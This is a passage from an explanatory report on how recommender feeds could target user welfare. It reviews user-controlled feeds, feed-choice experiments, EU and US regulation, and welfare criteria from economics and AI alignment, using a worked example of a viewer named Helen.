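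Some people do seek out a different feed. MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Users set the weights given to predicted engagement and to a "constructiveness" score, which rewards reasoning, curiosity and respect and penalizes scapegoating and toxicity. They can also choose where the posts come from. MySky doesn't yet take written requests, but its developers are considering them.

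The figure shows demand for a feed with adjustable aims, but not how many of its users have moved a slider or noticed a difference. Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed where a platform allows it. Choosing one that somebody else built takes much less effort.

### Can people tell which feed is better for them?

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of people in a 2026 American poll preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. The poll can't show whether liking algorithmic feeds leads people to use social media more or heavy use leads people to like those feeds. But the split means a company could reach a different conclusion about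 what its users want if it weighted their answers by hours of use instead of counting everyone equally.

Preferring chronological feeds is also different from preferring the posts in them. In the 2023 Twitter audit, people wanted the posts from both feeds about equally when they judged them one by one. Some of the 46 per cent may dislike the idea of a company choosing for them. That could be a good reason to give them the option, even if they end up no happier with what they read.

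Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can recognise the better of two recommenders when the difference is measurable. The 284 participants chose among lotteries, rather than posts or films, and each lottery paid \$0, \$5 or \$10. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. One algorithm then ranked lotteries by their value to that person. The other also considered the lotteries' cost to the platform, so it favoured lotteries the person would like but that paid less on average.

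Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, without being told how the algorithms differed. With the algorithm that served their interests, people picked the top item 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent with the platform's algorithm. The platform's algorithm cost them about \$0.57 per choice, after allowing for their attitudes to risk. So people responded to the difference in quality, at least in what they picked.

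Schleef then gave everyone \$1, which they could keep or spend on improving their chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten choices. The chance started at 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, people spent 14 cents in favour of the better algorithm, enough to raise the chance to 57 per cent. But their spending was largely unrelated to how much they had gained from that algorithm. Together, their gains, the time they had saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in spending.

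Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The experiment shows that people valued the better algorithm only roughly. It is less suited to showing whether they could have priced the algorithm accurately, because the monetary gain was too small to justify paying anything, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Someone who understood the stakes perfectly would have kept the dollar, so a group of such people would also have shown no relation between what they spent and how much they benefited.

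Choosing between feeds is harder in some ways than choosing between Schleef's lists, because users get no bonus payment showing which feed served them better. It may be easier in other ways, because people have years of experience with social media but had only twenty rounds with the lists. Either way, someone's choice of a feed is only modest evidence that it is the best one for them.

### What the law requires

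European law gives users some say over their feeds but doesn't generally require platforms to follow written instructions. The table draws on Trattner for the European measures and on Tech and Social Cohesion for the American ones.

| Measure | Status | Provisions on users' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If there are several ways of ordering content, users must have direct access to the choice. |
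| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | Very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one option per recommender that does not rely on profiling. |
| EU guidelines on protecting minors (2025) | Voluntary, but they inform assessments of compliance | Platforms should offer complete, permanent resets, and users' feedback should have swift, direct and lasting effects. |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | In preparation as of November 2026 | The work includes unfair personalisation. |
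| Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds bill | Model text for legislators | Platforms would have to let users state their preferences and take "all reasonable steps" to follow them. |
| Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act | Reported as passed | Platforms would have to provide accessible controls for content preferences and limit optimisation that ignores them. |

Tech and Social Cohesion writes that Minnesota has passed the act, but also that the act "would require" these controls, so it is unclear whether platforms already have this duty.

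A platform could apparently satisfy Article 27 by explaining that a written request is one signal among many. Article 38 helps people who don't want a profile at all, but not those who want a personalised feed without a particular topic. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its options without profiling persistent and easy to reach, and called the practice of switching users back a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their own wishes. The ruling concerned the choice of a feed, and Trattner wants the same persistence for requests to pause a topic.

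The Better Feeds bill comes closest to making written instructions binding, but platforms and regulators could disagree about whether "all reasonable steps" allows a later click to override an instruction. Trattner suggests testing corrections over time by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. A regulator could pause a topic for a month on a set of test accounts, open one related article on half of them, and count how often the topic returns on each half before the month ends.

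## Proposed welfare measures that do not assume one stable preference

A platform can pause a topic for a month without knowing whether the pause helps the user. A company that wants to measure welfare has to answer that question, and it needs a way to handle people who say one thing and do another. Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account of this in recommender research. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have made proposals that might supply one, though most of them developed their proposals for other purposes.

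Suppose Helen answers a survey at noon about what she would like her feed to show at midnight. She ranks a documentary first, a comedy second and celebrity gossip third. At midnight, offered the same three videos, she prefers the comedy to the gossip and the gossip to the documentary.

These rankings conflict only because both are about what to watch at midnight. If the noon ranking were about what to watch at noon, Helen might simply like documentaries when she is alert and comedies when she is tired.

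### Counting only the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) keeps choice as the guide to welfare but uses only the consistent parts. On its criterion, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Helen never picks the gossip when she could have the comedy, so replacing gossip with comedy in her feed would be an improvement. She picks the documentary over both at noon but picks either of them over the documentary at midnight. The criterion therefore doesn't rank the documentary against either, and replacing the comedy with it would count as neither an improvement nor a loss.

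Helen gave her noon ranking in answer to a question, without making a choice. Bernheim and Rangel accept any kind of evidence about what a person would choose, so her ranking can count if she would have queued the documentary at noon had the app let her.

They call the time of a choice an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect what people choose but shouldn't count in judging the result. Default settings and numbers displayed beside items are other examples. Hunger is different, because it affects how much someone enjoys a meal no matter who ordered it. By the same reasoning, Helen's tiredness while she watches should count, but not her tiredness while she chooses.

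Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of improvements by this criterion never leads back to where it started. They also prove that no other criterion that always accepts people's choices can rank more pairs of options. Under certain conditions, their approach amounts to treating Helen at noon and Helen at midnight as two people and counting a change as an improvement only if both gain.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when the first is available. Recommenders will often fail to meet this condition because they record thousands of choices per person, many of them careless. Suppose Helen picks the better of two videos 95 per cent of the time and her slips are independent. The chance that she has picked the better one every time is 36 per cent after 20 comparisons and 0.6 per cent after 100. A platform that uses the criterion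 can therefore rank fewer options as it collects more data. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion gives nearly the same answers as standard welfare economics when every choice is close to the best one, but this result doesn't cover choices that are rarely bad but sometimes far from the best.

### Who decides which choices are suspect?

Discarding some choices can add rankings but never removes any. If an analyst discards either Helen's answers at noon or what she does at midnight, her whole ranking from the other time stands.

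Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options, for example by overlooking some of them or wrongly predicting their consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit by a car. In a feed, Helen's choice of gossip over the documentary would be suspect if the documentary was forty swipes further down and she didn't know it was there. If she saw all three videos and was merely tired, she understood her options, so her choice would not be discarded on this ground.

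Evidence of other impairments can also justify discarding a choice. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near those cues are a poor guide to welfare. A platform would need evidence that a gossip thumbnail at midnight has a similar effect before discarding Helen's choice on these grounds.

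If Helen decides which of her choices should count, her decision may depend on the time of day. At noon she may well favour her noon answers, and at midnight her midnight choices. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just one more choice, and that giving it a higher status is arbitrary.

In practice, an analyst decides which choice situations to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding doubtful situations only provisionally, so that anyone who disagrees can restore them and see which conclusions change. Platforms would do well to adopt this rule because they have an interest in discarding choices that make their rankings look bad. Bernheim later presented a revised framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describing it as practical and broad enough to include other approaches.

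### What Helen would want if she made no mistakes

Economists who correct preferences try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker would have a doctor do this when choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's answers to an earlier survey are inconsistent, so the doctor fits a model that includes known biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, then removes the biases and uses the rest of the model to choose.

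A simple model of this kind fits Helen's rankings. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to learning something, and $1-w$ the weight she gives to relaxing:

$$\text{value} = w \times \text{learning} + (1-w) \times \text{relaxation}$$

Suppose the documentary scores 8 out of 10 for learning and 3 for relaxation, the comedy scores 2 and 9, and the gossip scores 1 and 7.

| Weight on learning | Documentary | Comedy | Gossip |
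|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Helen at noon) | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.45 | 5.25 | 5.85 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 (Helen at midnight) | 4.5 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

The comedy ranks above the gossip at every weight, but the documentary's rank depends on $w$. To correct Helen's preferences, an analyst has to decide which weight is mistaken. She may overrate learning at noon because she isn't tired yet, or underrate it at midnight because she is. A compromise weight of 0.45 produces a ranking that she didn't express at either time.

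Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no correct preference to recover. They imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that facts and logic must settle how to weigh health against pleasure. If reasoning leaves this open, SuperReasoner can choose according to the display, as Joe does, without making an error. If he did need a fixed preference to be rational, he would have to make one up, and it would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

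Even if Helen made no errors, she could still want the documentary at noon and the comedy at midnight. Beck's standard of coherent attitudes doesn't favour one ranking either, because Helen could make her attitudes coherent by settling on either one.

Corrections are easier to justify when the mistake is about facts. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because people prefer to pay less for the same thing. Similarly, if Helen taps on the gossip because its headline promises a wedding that the video never mentions, the platform can safely discount the tap. Discounting taps on every false headline would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't settle how much Helen should care about learning.

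### Opportunity when attention is scarce

Robert Sugden does not think inconsistent preferences are a fault that economists should repair. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he suggests that the best explanations of human decisions may not use coherent preferences. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he therefore judges economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, because he thinks opportunity and responsibility have moral value. *Taking psychology seriously* says he later held that more opportunity is in everyone's interest, whether or not their decisions reveal well-ordered preferences. It calls this a step in the right direction, but objects that Sugden still takes too little from psychology.

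On this view, a platform should keep all three videos available to Helen at noon and at midnight and leave the choice to her. Removing the gossip would make things worse, whatever she said at noon. It is less clear what the platform should do if she asks at noon to have gossip blocked until morning, because granting the request gives her an option at noon but takes one away at midnight.

The main difficulty with the opportunity criterion is that a recommender has to put something first. Infante and colleagues discuss Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria director who must arrange the food somehow, knowing that customers tend to take what is prominent. Those customers can see every dish, but a streaming service may offer Helen 100,000 videos, of which she will notice perhaps 30 in an evening. If her opportunities include the whole catalogue, every ranking gives her the same opportunities,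 and the criterion can't distinguish a good feed from a bad one. If they include only the 30 videos she notices, adding one means dropping another, so no feed offers strictly more than another.

A longer list of options can also leave people choosing nothing. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case, based loosely on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, in which a person chooses strawberry jam when there is one other flavour but takes no jam when there are thirty, even though the larger display still includes strawberry and so offers more opportunity.

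Platforms could let people choose the order as well as the items. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that Kolluri and colleagues built a system that lets users re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 value dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness. These controls give people a further opportunity, but the feed still needs an order for everyone who hasn't used them.

### Well-being scores and estimated regret

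A company could set preferences aside and ask Helen how satisfied she is with her life. Bernheim finds it intuitively appealing to treat welfare as well-being, but thinks that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties. There are also practical difficulties. Infante and colleagues cite evidence of "focusing illusions", in which people who judge their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. When Helen judges her evenings, she may give learning a weight near 0.7 if she has just answered a question about what she learned this week, but nearer 0.3 if the question was about how stressed she is. Two versions of the same questionnaire would then produce her noon and midnight rankings.

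Well-being scores are also too coarse for ranking videos. One answer covers hundreds of videos, and a change to the ranking usually affects well-being very little. The scores seem more useful as an occasional check on a ranking than as its objective.

Ugurel and Yabe propose estimating how much better or worse off a single suggestion would leave someone. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, they subtract the cost of a trip from the benefit of the activity at the end of it, and consider two rules. Under one, the system makes a suggestion only if it is sufficiently confident that the person will be at least as well off as if they had not gone. Under the other, it makes a suggestion only if the expected regret is low enough, where the regret of recommending activity $k$ is

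$$R_k = \max_j U_j - U_k$$

and $U_j$ is the net benefit of activity $j$. If nothing passes, the system offers something safer or stays silent.

To apply the confidence rule to Helen, suppose that sleep is worth 5 to her on the scale used above, that the system's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system must be 80 per cent sure.

| | Chance of beating sleep, by noon weights | Chance of beating sleep, by midnight weights |
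|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 93% | 31% |
| Comedy | 18% | 97% |
| Gossip | 1% | 58% |

The system would show the user the documentary if it used her noon weights and the comedy if it used her midnight weights. If it had to be 80 per cent sure of a recommendation under both sets of weights, it would show her nothing, and she might go to bed. This requirement has an advantage over engagement as a target because it gives the system a reason to stop recommending, but someone still has to choose the weights.

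The regret rule is stricter than the paper's description of it. The paper describes regret as a comparison with what the person would have chosen alone, but the formula compares the recommendation with the best available activity. If Helen would otherwise have watched gossip, recommending the comedy helps her. By her noon weights, though, the formula still gives the comedy a regret of 2.4, because the documentary would have been better. The formula also calculates regret from a model of her utility, not from what she reports the next morning. Ugurel and Yabe tested both rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation.

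### Estimating value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat an item's value to a user as something that can't be observed directly, much as psychologists treat intelligence. They estimate the probability that a user valued an item from everything the user did with it, treating each click, reply or complaint as imperfect evidence. Behavioural data alone don't show which actions indicate value, so the method needs one trusted signal, called an anchor. On Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on something they value.

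The argument is easiest to follow if pressing the button depends only on whether the user values the item. Then, for any other behaviour $b$, such as a click:

$$P(\text{press} \mid b) = P(\text{press} \mid \text{valued})\,P(\text{valued} \mid b) + P(\text{press} \mid \text{not valued})\,[1 - P(\text{valued} \mid b)]$$

The platform can count how often users press the button on items they click. If it knows the two press rates on the right-hand side, and they differ, it can solve for the only unknown, $P(\text{valued} \mid b)$. Suppose users press the button on 10 per cent of the items they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 4 per cent of the items they click, they did not value 40 per cent of those items and valued the other 60 per cent. If they press it on only 1 per cent of the items they reply to, they valued 90 per cent of those.

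The platform can't observe the 10 per cent either. It could calculate that rate by assuming, as Milli and colleagues do, that users value half of all items. If users press the button on 5 per cent of all items, and only on items they don't value, they press it on 10 per cent of the items they don't value. Milli and colleagues say that the choice of one half matters little because it only rescales the results. That is reasonable for ranking. But a platform that refitted the model every year with the same assumption would find every year that users valued half of what they saw, so it could not tell whether they were becoming better off.

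People often open an item before deciding to press the button for fewer like it, so clicks and presses are correlated. A model that ignores this treats clicking as a sign of dislike. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued an item, given each behaviour.

| Behaviour | All signals treated as independent | Effect of opening an item on presses ignored | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
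| Clicked | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

To build the full model, Milli and colleagues had to estimate how often people open items they value and items they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of those the algorithm chose. The estimates therefore assume that the algorithm is better than random selection at finding items users value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

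The choice of anchor also affects what "value" means. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, but Epstein and colleagues later found that the posts people replied to on X did not match their values. Someone who can't resist an argument may reply without ever asking to see less. Helen might ask to see less gossip at noon and fewer documentaries at midnight, and the model would combine both into a single measure of value.

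Differences between groups can cause errors too. If one group presses the button on only 5 per cent of the items it doesn't value, a model that assumes 10 per cent will underestimate that group's dissatisfaction by half.

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications for millions of Twitter users. They judged it by whether the estimates looked sensible, and deliberately left out engagement figures. They suggest checking whether the estimates predict survey answers, and whether more people complain or quit once a platform uses the estimates, but they report neither result.

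### Choosing aims for everyone

Helen's rankings give no weight to the celebrity in the gossip video or to the people who made the documentary. Stray and colleagues, in their 2022 synthesis, start instead from values, what people or groups consider important in life, and want designers to consult everyone affected, including people who don't use the platform. They compiled a list of values from earlier reviews and several ethical traditions, then had roughly 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, rate and discuss them. They don't present the list as universal, and 40 professionals are unlikely to represent the views of billions of users.

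Even with an agreed list, values such as free expression and safety can still conflict. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) proposes using social choice functions, which combine the benefits to different people into one objective, to handle trade-offs between people. It argues that giving each user their favourite item can be short-sighted, because creators need an audience.

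Suppose eight viewers value a comedy at 6 and a documentary at 5, while two others value the documentary at 9 and the comedy at 2. If everyone gets their favourite, the total is 66. But the documentary maker needs three viewers to continue, so they quit and the total falls to 52 from the next month. Sending one comedy fan to the documentary each month keeps the total at 65. This is better under a welfare function that adds up everyone's benefit, but not under one that rules out making anyone worse off for the sake of others. If the comedy fans took turns, each would give up one point every eight months.

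The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment described earlier, tested rankings with social aims during and after the 2024 American election campaign. Four of its five designs were meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Stray and colleagues measured how people felt about each party and whether they would be comfortable having friends from the other party. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

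| Design | Political hostility | Reported experience on the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Constructive posts moved up, toxic ones down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Credible news added | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Posts that challenge political stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

The combined effect on hostility included a drop of about 1.5 points, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one. That would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. Part of the drop came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so a platform wouldn't necessarily lose engagement by trying to reduce hostility.

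The result for hostility passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the study had ten main outcomes. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be 40 per cent. A separate ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar fall of 2.1 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect might be larger if a platform made the change for everybody, since the browser extension could not alter feeds on phones or give creators a reason to post differently.

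An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, published in 2026, is further evidence that changing the ranking can help. Simple changes to how an algorithm selected content affected the beliefs people formed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*.

Researchers and expert judges chose the aims and designs of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. It therefore shows that a ranking can serve a social aim, but not that users would have collectively chosen that aim. The standard deviations also don't determine whether a small fall in hostility is worth a slightly worse experience, because the two effects are on different scales.

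### Norms for a recommender's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for AI systems. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that people can't always compare their values on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to each system's social role, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

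A librarian, for example, helps readers find what they ask for, suggests books they may not know, and keeps their borrowing private. None of this requires a theory of each reader's welfare. A recommender with similar standards wouldn't have to decide which of Helen's rankings is the true one. It might play her the comedy at midnight, leave the documentary where she can find it, and not exploit her tiredness to keep her up.

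People may disagree about a recommender's role, however. A video app works partly like a library, partly like a broadcaster and partly like a friend sharing gossip. A public broadcaster might reasonably put the documentary first, but people would soon tire of a friend who recommended one every night. Someone would also have to organise the negotiation, and the standards could depend on who took part.

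### What the proposals require

The table lists which of the six conditions for a valid welfare target each proposal can do without.

| Proposal | Conditions it drops | What it needs instead | Test by its proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices only | Stability, procedure invariance | Choices from many situations and a rule for suspect ones | Theory |
| Corrected preferences | Stability and procedure invariance in what people say and do | A standard for what counts as a mistake | Economic models |
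| Opportunity | Stability, procedure invariance, independence from the recommender, authority | A way to compare options when attention is scarce | Economic model |
| Well-being scores | Authority of preferences | Questions that don't shift people's focus | Used to judge rankings in field experiments |
| Estimated regret | Authority of choices | A model of the user's utility and alternatives | Simulation |
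| One trusted signal | Procedure invariance and authority, except for the anchor | An anchor and an assumed share of valued items | Fitted to Twitter data, with no user outcomes |
| Collectively chosen aims | Authority | A fair process for choosing aims | Six-month field experiment, with aims chosen by experts |
| Role-based norms | Stability, procedure invariance, authority | Agreement on the role and its standards | Philosophical argument |

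Most of the measures that use Helen's choices or answers are still valid only if the recommender did not produce those choices or answers. Suppose that after a year of midnight comedies, Helen puts the comedy first at noon as well. Applied to her recent choices, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would now rank it above both other videos. Her estimated regret would fall, and she would probably press "See less often" fewer times. A platform could therefore score better on all three measures by changing what Helen wants at noon.
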